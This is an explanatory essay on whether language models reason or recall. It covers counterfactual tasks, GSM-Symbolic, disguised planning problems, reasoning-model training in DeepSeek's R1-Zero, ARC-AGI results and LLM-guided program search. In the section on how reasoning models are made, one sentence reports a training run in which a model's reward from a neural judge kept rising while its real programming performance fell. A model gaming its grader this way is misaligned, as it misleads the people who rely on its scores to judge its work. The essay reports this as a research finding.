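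These results rule out a general skill that works equally well under any convention. They do not show pure recitation either, because GPT-4 got some base-9 sums right, and guessing would almost never do that. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. They also found that where GPT-4 did better on the ordinary version of a task, it tended to do better on the changed version, and they concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They accept that people would probably slow down in base 9 too, but expect them to reach the right answer if they have enough time to think and revise. GPT-4 had little of that time, and later training gave models more.

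In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system trained to predict text should lean towards probable text, even when a task has exactly one right answer and probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple tasks, including ciphers, word reversal and Pig Latin.

GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The cipher results closely match Chollet's remark. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common online than a shift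 of 12, and GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" perfectly at 13. At 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These cipher results are the behavioural evidence that bears most directly on next-token training. An error-free ciphertext determines every letter of the answer, so a good predictor's prior expectations should not affect its output, but GPT-4's had a large effect. In 2024 McCoy and several of the same co-authors repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better, especially on the rare variants, but it still did better when the answer was probable text. Favouring probable text is a bias in a procedure, which training can reduce without quite eliminating, and it does not show that the model lacks the procedure.

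### Word problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on the school arithmetic that Chollet had dismissed as a memory test. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A student who understands the original question should do about as well on the new versions. They also lengthened some questions with extra clauses and added irrelevant remarks to others. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's "were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

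The percentages below are for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs match patterns and do not reason formally. The finding that drew the most attention, that scores fall when only names and numbers change, is also the study's weakest. Gemma 2 27B lost 3.7 points, but with only 100 questions, chance alone could easily account for a gap of that size.

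Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models with a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others in every version. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy, and for five of those the effect disappeared under each of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple team reported, so some of the drop in accuracy came from ordinary difficulty with arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results lose significance under the assumptions their critics prefer.

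A defender of the original study can answer that random rewordings are too mild a test. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the rewordings that hurt performance most. They measured how far a model's written solution strayed from its solutions to versions it had got right, then changed one name or number at a time to increase that distance. Performance dropped by up to five times as much as with random sampling. At moderate distances the models mostly made small arithmetic errors, and at large distances their reasoning itself failed. But a thorough enough search will find a worst case for any imperfect solver, including a human one. The seven models tested in *LPDS* were also well behind the best models of 2026.

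The effect of the irrelevant remarks is harder to explain away, and Długosz and colleagues left those remarks out of their analysis. A reader may assume the small kiwis matter because every number in a school problem usually does, but that doesn't explain all the cases. In a question about what Liam should pay now for school supplies, which mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Showing a model eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question generally didn't help either. Still, the scores in the last column rise steeply with the strength of the model, which would be unexpected if the failure came from the nature of next-token prediction.

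### Plans with disguised names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what ordinary LLMs do "approximate retrieval". His group's best test of the idea uses Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which the solver moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The group made a "mystery" version by replacing the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. The logic is identical, so a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well, but text about stacking blocks no longer helps an LLM with the mystery version.

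Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary LLM, the largest Llama 3.1, solved 62.6% of them in plain wording, but no ordinary LLM solved even 5% when the words were disguised. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained how to translate the words back. These results are strong evidence that the models relied on familiar words.

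The same paper tested o1-preview in the week after its release. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group found the same pattern in delivery logistics, where the model solved 94% of plain problems and 52% of disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues granted that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" and a different kind of model. But it solved only 23.6% of Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When they made the goal impossible, it identified the problem as unsolvable 27% of the time and produced a complete plan 54% of the time.

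Kambhampati proposes using the LLM to generate ideas and a reliable checker to reject invalid plans. This still makes sense where mistakes have serious consequences. The claim that LLMs can't plan has held up less well. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, gave them to models without tools, and checked every plan with a validation program.

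In this test GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245. The strongest of three conventional planners, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 152, so the meaning of the names had still helped it substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 231.

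Random names do not hide a problem's structure, and Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains. For example, it recognised a grid with pushable objects as the puzzle game Sokoban, and some of its success there may depend on having read about the game. But it never identified the other four domains, and on those it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with the original names. Retrieval by surface resemblance cannot explain that result. Retrieval of general planning strategies might, but critics would then have to explain how applying general strategies to an unrecognised problem differs from reasoning. Conventional planners are still much cheaper to run, and they can guarantee the shortest plan, which no LLM can.

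Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made the opposite case and drew far more attention. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on puzzles that can be enlarged indefinitely by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers took as a fundamental limit.

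*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, appeared within weeks and makes three objections that anyone can check. First, some of the puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on them isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Second, some required answers too long for the models to write out. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. Third, the length of an answer is a poor guide to difficulty, since every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a short rule. These objections are reason to discount some of the zeros, but they don't prove that the models would have solved every puzzle whose solution they could have written out. GPT-5's long plans are better evidence on that point.

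### Whether errors pile up

One possible explanation for failures on long answers is that small mistakes accumulate. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, has made this argument in talks since 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can never recover from one. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite the same exponential decline as a reason to distrust LLMs on long problems.

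Now suppose the model rereads its work, and catches and corrects 90% of its errors. The error rate that matters is then 0.001.

| Errors left per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

A round of correction that catches 90% of errors allows answers ten times as long before the model becomes just as likely to fail. Three such rounds would cut an error rate of 1% per token to 0.001%, and a 10,000-token answer would then succeed 90% of the time. Each round adds only one more pass of checking but multiplies the workable length by ten, provided that the checks are independent. They often aren't, because a model that has misread a question is likely to misread it again.

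The formula's weakest point is its assumption that errors are independent. If 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but all the errors fall in the one problem in ten that the model has misunderstood, then nine answers in ten are perfect at any length. The formula would predict almost no perfect answers among long ones. A wrong token also doesn't usually ruin the answer, because the model reads everything it has written and can correct a bad line and still reach a good answer.

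The planning results let us test LeCun's formula. o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems that needed between 2 and 16 steps. Even if all of them took only two steps, which is the assumption most favourable to LeCun because it gives the highest error rate per step, independent errors would leave 64% of 40-step plans correct. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of problems with 20 to 40 steps, so something other than accumulating errors was lowering its score, perhaps a limit on how long it could think. GPT-5 departs from the formula in the other direction. One of its valid plans in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps. If it had even a one-in-ten chance of getting that plan right, its error rate was about 0.13% per step, and lower still per token, since each step takes several tokens. The task, carrying passengers in a lift, is repetitive, so this one plan is weak evidence about harder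 domains. LeCun's formula describes a system that never revisits its earlier steps, and it was a fair warning about models that answer in one go.

### Text, goals and the world

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has an objection that doesn't depend on how well LLMs score on planning tests. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that intelligence means achieving goals, and that a text predictor has none. In his view, producing the next word doesn't change the world, and the model gets no feedback on whether it did well. An LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. When an LLM's answer has an unexpected result, the model doesn't change in response.

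Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good starting point, or prior, for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior has to be about some truth, and that without a goal there is no truth for it to be about. Patel's reply is stronger for reasoning models than Sutton allowed, because reinforcement learning gives them a goal. Sutton regarded mathematics as a special case, in which one works out the consequences of assumptions instead of finding out how the world behaves. But a program either runs or crashes, and a model that learns from running programs is learning from the consequences of its actions. Sutton's remaining objection concerns models after release, when their weights no longer change. The disagreement is then about whether adapting within a context window counts as learning, and the small transformers that recover a new rule from 40 examples suggest that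 it sometimes should.

LeCun also bases his case on what people learn outside text. In a March 2025 interview with the *Big Technology Podcast*, reported by the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said that a typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Yet a four-year-old, he said, has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model. He said that scaling up LLMs would never reach human-level AI, because an LLM has a gigantic memory and power of retrieval but does not invent new solutions. The comparison of data is weaker than it looks, since much of the raw data is repeated from one nearly identical moment of vision to the next. Models have also since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which counts against his claim about invention. LeCun is now building an alternative to LLMs,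 and early in 2026 he co-wrote a paper arguing that human intelligence is itself less general than people suppose, and that AI should aim at specialised abilities.

Gary Marcus has worried about how neural networks handle novelty for longer than anyone else discussed here. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0. When he gave it numbers ending in 1, it still wrote 0 at the end, whereas a person would have copied the 1. The network that kept using its old table after its labels were shuffled failed in a similar way. Marcus's reaction to GPT-6 Astra showed that his position in 2026 is milder than his reputation suggests.

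Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied analogy in people and machines for four decades, is also cautious. In March 2026, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she agreed with LeCun that people are not all that general, and attributed much of human generality to social life. She said that dealing with novelty takes something like a collection of world models, together with analogy, and that she did not think LLMs had that capacity yet. ARC-AGI-3, whose games require this capacity, had only just appeared, and the high scores on it came six months later.

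By August she was emphasizing measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she called AI an "alien intelligence" and proposed studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. The cautionary example in that conversation is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans was reading the questioner's posture, and he stopped answering correctly when a psychologist arranged for the questioner not to know the answer. Replacing every name in a planning problem with a random string is a similar control, and Llama 3.1 failed it as completely as Hans failed his.

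## What changed when models were trained to reason before answering?

Most of the failures that critics collected came from models that answered without reasoning first. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024, and other companies soon built their own. At the time, the best ARC-AGI-1 score for a model that answers directly was about 5%. By June 2026, a reasoning model had scored 98.5%.

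### How a reasoning model is made

OpenAI has kept its recipe private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest case is a model named R1-Zero, which went straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions to imitate in between. One round of the training goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. The solutions differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A short instruction asks for the reasoning first and the answer after it.
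2. An ordinary program marks each solution by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running the code on test cases. There is also a reward for keeping to the format, but nothing marks the reasoning itself.
3. The software compares each solution with the others on the same question. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
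4. The training procedure shifts the weights so that the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of the rest become less probable. Then the next round starts with the changed model.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is nearly 4. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model can sometimes solve. To keep training stable, DeepSeek also capped the effect of any single change in probability and penalised drift away from a reference copy of the model, which it replaced every 400 rounds.

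DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training, in which the model produced more than five million solutions. The computing cost about $200,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of the base model. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Self-correction became more common during training even though it was not rewarded directly. Suppose a direct solution is right 40% of the time, and adding a check repairs half of the failures. Solutions with a check then succeed 70% of the time and receive more reward on average, so training makes checking more common. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and rose sharply after round 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sudden discovery,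 but it had also doubled the maximum length of a solution at round 8,200, which removed a penalty on rechecking.

The procedure can only strengthen solutions that the model already writes occasionally, so it depends heavily on what the model learned from next-token training. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training text. It also acknowledges that the web pages it used included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's reasoning was less independent of other models than its name suggests.

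The method also needs a reliable way to grade answers. In one run, a second neural network judged how helpful the answers were, and the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

### What more thinking buys

DeepSeek compared its finished model, R1, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though this used more tokens than R1 did. On the AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model can build on an earlier failure within a chain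 of thought, but not across separate attempts.

A model's separate attempts can include right answers that a vote misses. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on worked mathematics. The model's most probable answer was right for about 40% of 500 test problems, but at least one of 64 attempts was right for nearly 85%. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would almost never fail all 64. So roughly 15% of the problems were out of its reach in practice, and for many of the others the difficulty was picking out the right attempt.

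On ARC-AGI-1, models also scored higher when they used more tokens. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). OpenAI's o1 has settings for how long it thinks. OpenAI ran o3-preview, an early version of o1's successor, many times on each puzzle.

| System | Average tokens per puzzle | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 11,000 | 14% |
| R1 | 6,000 | 15.8% |
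| o1, low | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | 87.5% |

ARC Prize describes the gain as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of points. But each doubling added about 9 points between o1's low and high settings, and less than 2 between the two o3-preview settings. This is partly because o3-preview was closer to the maximum score, and probably also because o1 was extending one line of thought while o3-preview was mostly making repeated attempts.

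### The record on the static puzzles

Scaling up models that answer directly barely raised scores on ARC. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored near 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. By then, blind program search had reached up to 50%.

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported results for OpenAI's o3-preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, the model took 1.3 minutes and cost about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it took 13.8 minutes and cost $4,560. These costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised more than once by analogy with other OpenAI models. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison.

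The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. In the same tests, Grok 3, a large xAI model that answered directly, scored 5.5%, while the smaller Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5% with a little reasoning. Both cost about one cent a puzzle. Llama 4 Maverick, without reasoning, scored 4.4%.

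Reasoning models lost most of their gains on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored 6.5%, and the best system then tested, Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% late in 2025, at $0.81 a puzzle.

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 90% on both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, and 98.5% and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Ten entries share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, though it still distinguishes them from weaker ones. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a small NVIDIA model, scored 22.7% on it in October and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

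The price fell even faster than the error rate. Claude Opus 4.8, at its lowest setting, scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. This matched o3-preview's best score at about one seven-thousandth of the cost. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 scored 62% at the low setting and 72% at medium, and the high setting added less than half a point.

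Models that answer without reasoning have not made similar gains. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base LLMs still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It counts any model without a reasoning stage as a base LLM, even one trained further for conversation. The ARC Prize Foundation takes the low scores as proof that these models only memorise and interpolate, but the scores could also be low because a model that answers directly has too few computing steps. The two explanations differ on what training can fix. R1-Zero improved using the same network with new weights and more room to write, which suggests that too few steps, and too little practice in using them, explain much of the poor performance.

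### Is a chain of thought a search for a program?

When o3-preview appeared, Chollet proposed an explanation that kept his earlier theory of stored programs. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each a program in ordinary language, to find the new combination a puzzle needs, and that the base model suggests where to look. He guessed that a second model judges the candidates in a way not too different from Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, uses this method to try many continuations of a game and spend more effort on those that turn out well.

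Language models can use this kind of explicit search. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps, software keeps them as branches of a tree, and a search procedure decides which to extend and when to go back. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* reduces such methods to abandoning an attempt that looks bad and restarting from a promising earlier point. On the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, tree search used about a quarter as much computation as independent attempts.

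R1 does none of this. Its software produces one token after another until the answer is complete, and any change of approach happens in the text. Bad ideas stay there, so the model can still read them while trying the next one. ARC Prize's January 2025 analysis accordingly labels R1 and o1 "no search" and o3-preview "search + sampling", though it calls its account of the OpenAI systems speculation.

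Outsiders can't inspect o3-preview to see whether software keeps a set of branches and chooses among them, so their best clue is the token count. The model used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both test settings, with 335,000 tokens per puzzle across 6 samples in one and 57 million across 1,024 in the other. The extra tokens in the larger setting therefore came from running more samples, whereas Chollet argued that a puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. A single plain chain of reasoning could account for each sample, since DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens in one solution. A search could still be hidden within each sample, but the token counts are no reason to assume one.

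On some problems, the chains look like searches. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) uses a language model to label how each thought relates to earlier ones, then draws the chain as a tree. Examples from a DeepSeek model show repeated backtracking on a mathematics problem, many parallel starts on a programming problem, and hardly any branching on a science question. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), Cui and Ye found similar behaviour in a model that reasons in internal numbers rather than words, though nobody had built a search procedure into it. They decoded which answer the model rated most likely at each step of a multiple-choice question. The model spread its probability over the options, then concentrated it on one, and in 32% of cases switched to another, usually away from the most tempting wrong option. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong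 options with implausible ones, the exploration phase became 54% shorter.

Teaching a model to write out a textbook search works less well. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written traces of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The models became wordy, and no other search strategy did significantly better. A model trained on traces that left out the last step of the search solved every problem the original had solved, and more.

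Chollet was probably right that reasoning models search, but probably wrong to compare this to tree search. A trained network can propose an idea, test it, drop it and try another within a single text, and it learns when to do so from rewards on final answers. His description of the model's chains of thought as programs is harder to defend, because a step such as "recolour the grey shape" has no fixed meaning that a computer must follow, and the model may carry it out wrongly. One could test his description by changing a step in the middle of a chain and checking whether the answer changes to match, as a program's output would if someone edited a line of its code.

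By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had put the claim more modestly, writing that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as" a natural-language program that moves the model from one internal state to another. In their example, an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Google's Deep Think mode used 138,000. They interpret the longer chain as more rounds of exploring and checking, though they admit that longer chains are not always necessary.

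### What Chollet changed his mind about

When ARC Prize first responded to o1 in 2024, it still explained the model's performance in terms of retrieval, saying that o1 made fewer mistakes when its training data contained similar sequences of steps. Three months later Chollet wrote that LLMs had lacked the ability to recombine what they know for a new task, and that "the o series of models fixes that". He called o3 a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

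In its expensive setting, o3-preview passed the 80% mark that Chollet had given Patel, but it had trained on public ARC puzzles, so it didn't strictly meet his condition of no preparation for the test. Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got this result by putting more computing power into GPT-4. He was right that more next-token training had not been enough. But DeepSeek built R1-Zero without changing the architecture of its base model, so "architecture" is misleading if it refers to the design of the network.

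He also thought that such systems depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. About a month later, results from R1-Zero contradicted this. It was trained without such examples and scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, against 15.8% for R1, which was trained with them. ARC Prize immediately called R1-Zero the more important of the two models.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence" and that the invention of trained chains of thought was as important as that of the transformer. But they said a reasoning model does reliably well only where its base model was trained on enough text about the field and its answers can be checked. They argued that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way, and that building a machine that adapts as efficiently as a person will require new ideas.

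Some evidence supports the first condition. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought its largest gains in mathematics and science, and ARC Prize found o1 surprisingly weak on professional law. But this pattern may mostly reflect which subjects have answers that a program can mark, and DeepSeek was surprised to see R1 improve on humanities questions too. The contrast with people also seems too sharp, since a person who has never studied law reasons badly about it as well. A stronger reason for caution is that ARC Prize suspects developers' models have trained, by accident or design, on many ARC-like puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", following ARC's colour code, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours.

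## How can a language model guide a search for programs?

A computer can check a program by running it on a puzzle's demonstrations, which it can't do with a chain of thought, so a search can try millions of candidate programs. The difficulty is producing the right one before time or money runs out. Researchers worked on this problem long before LLMs existed, and their methods help explain what an LLM adds.

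### Search without a guide

Enumerative search starts from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language designed for one kind of problem. A DSL for ARC might contain operations such as "rotate the grid", "find the largest object" and "recolour". The search builds programs from these operations, usually trying the shortest first, and drops each program as soon as it gets one cell of a demonstration wrong.

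A top-down search begins with one empty slot and fills it with an operation, which opens new slots for that operation's inputs. A bottom-up search begins with small complete pieces, such as "the colour of the odd cell", and joins them into larger ones. Either way, each extra step multiplies the number of programs by the number of operations. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs, and a computer that tests a million programs a second can test them all in less than two minutes. Testing all the six-step programs would take it about 12 days, and the eight-step ones more than 300 years.

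In *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026), plain enumeration with a published DSL of 320 rules solved four of 100 ARC puzzles, with a limit of a million programs or five minutes per puzzle. The blind searches that won the 2020 competition did better, but they faced the same growth in the number of candidate programs. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Chollet described this as the reverse of the problem with neural networks, which need a great deal of data. A program search can work from two or three examples but has too many candidates to search through.

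### What a guide is worth

A guide changes which programs the search tries first. Suppose that it looks at the demonstrations and writes the right program with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, the chance that at least one program is correct is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Drawing 1,000 programs at random from the 100 million four-step ones would find a particular program about 0.001% of the time. So a model that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 is still very useful, as long as checking its programs and rejecting the wrong ones takes little compute.

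| Chance per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Making ten times as many attempts compensates for a guide that is ten times worse. If a set of puzzles has about as many with a p (the chance that one attempt succeeds) near 0.01 as near 0.001 or 0.0001, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly the same number of new puzzles within reach, so the score rises with the logarithm of the computing power. But if the guide never proposes an operation that a puzzle needs, p is zero and no number of attempts will solve it.

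The system also has to recognise the right program when it has one. Majority voting over GPT-4o's answers to competition problems gained little, partly because nothing marked the right answers. Checking candidates against the demonstrations works much better. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026), choosing candidates by their accuracy on the demonstrations achieved about 95% of what a perfect judge could have achieved with the same candidates. But a wrong program can also fit the demonstrations. The rule "use the colour in the top row" fits both demonstrations of the made-up puzzle and fails its test. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), about 9% of the programs that fitted all the demonstrations gave a wrong answer on the test input.

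### DreamCoder's growing library

Before LLMs, the guide was usually a neural network trained for one DSL. Kevin Ellis and colleagues built a system, *DreamCoder* (2020), that trains such a network and extends the language at the same time. It alternates between a waking phase and two sleep phases:

1. While awake, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, and the network suggests which operations each task is likely to need.
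2. In the first sleep phase, it looks for pieces that recur in the programs it found and adds them to its library as new operations.
3. In the second, it draws random programs from the enlarged library, treats each as the solution to an imaginary task (a "fantasy"), and trains the network to recognise which program goes with which task.

The third phase gives the network as many practice problems as training requires, each with a known answer. The second phase shortens the programs. Suppose a puzzle needs four steps from 100 operations, and the system has already stored the first two steps as one operation and the last two as another. The solution is then a two-step program from 102 operations, and there are 10,404 such programs instead of 100 million. But each added operation also gives the search one more option at every step. If the library grows to 200 operations and a new puzzle needs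 four of them, there are 1.6 billion programs to consider, 16 times as many as before. A new operation is therefore worth adding only if it is useful in many programs.

In each of the eight domains where DreamCoder was applied, its neural network started with no knowledge and learned only from the tasks and from practice problems that DreamCoder generated, whereas an LLM has already been trained on an enormous amount of code.

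### Thousands of programs from a language model

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used an LLM to guide a program search on ARC-AGI-1 without a DSL. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by how well they reproduced the demonstrations. *State of the art*, a web page that collects ARC methods, lists his score as 50% on the public test set. He wrote on Redwood Research's blog that the work took him about six days, including time spent on example prompts and on better ways to write the grids as text. In ARC Prize's table for 2024, his system scored 43% on unpublished puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o on its own.

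Knoop, the co-founder of ARC Prize, reported that the verified version used 2,048 programs per puzzle and that its score rose with the logarithm of that number. He estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, which is nearly 16 doublings of 2,048, at about three points per doubling. He also noted that a person checks only a couple of ideas per puzzle. That is a reasonable objection to the method's efficiency, but the results also showed that GPT-4o, which most people then regarded as hopeless at ARC, gave some useful probability to the right program for about half the puzzles.

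Calling an LLM at every one of the millions of choices in a large enumerative search would take too much compute. Hinnerichs and colleagues instead ask the LLM for a handful of complete programs before the search begins, and use those to guide it. At each open slot, the search gives early priority to the operation that the LLM's programs used in the same surroundings. It also treats pieces that recur in those programs as single operations. With the same 320-rule DSL on which plain enumeration failed, the LLM's own programs solved 13% of the ARC puzzles, and the guided search solved 40%.

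Their experiments also show how a guide can make a search worse. Earlier methods of this kind ranked each operation by how often the LLM had used it, so they could almost never reach operations it had not used. On 587 problems about manipulating binary numbers, where the LLM's proposals were poor, two such methods solved 102 and 57, while enumeration without a guide solved 302. The NARCISSUS search solved 350 because it gives every operation a minimum score, so p never falls to zero.

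### Revising near misses

With simple sampling, the LLM starts every attempt from scratch. An evolutionary search keeps the better attempts and asks the LLM to improve them. If the right program needs an idea that the LLM has one time in 50 and details that it gets right one time in 20, the LLM will get both right in a single attempt about once in 1,000 tries. If the system can tell that a program has the right idea but the wrong details, it needs about 50 attempts to get the idea and another 20 to fix the details, or 70 in all. Evolutionary search reduces the number of attempts this way only when near misses score better than complete failures. This is often true of ARC grids, since a nearly correct program usually gets most cells or some of the demonstrations right.

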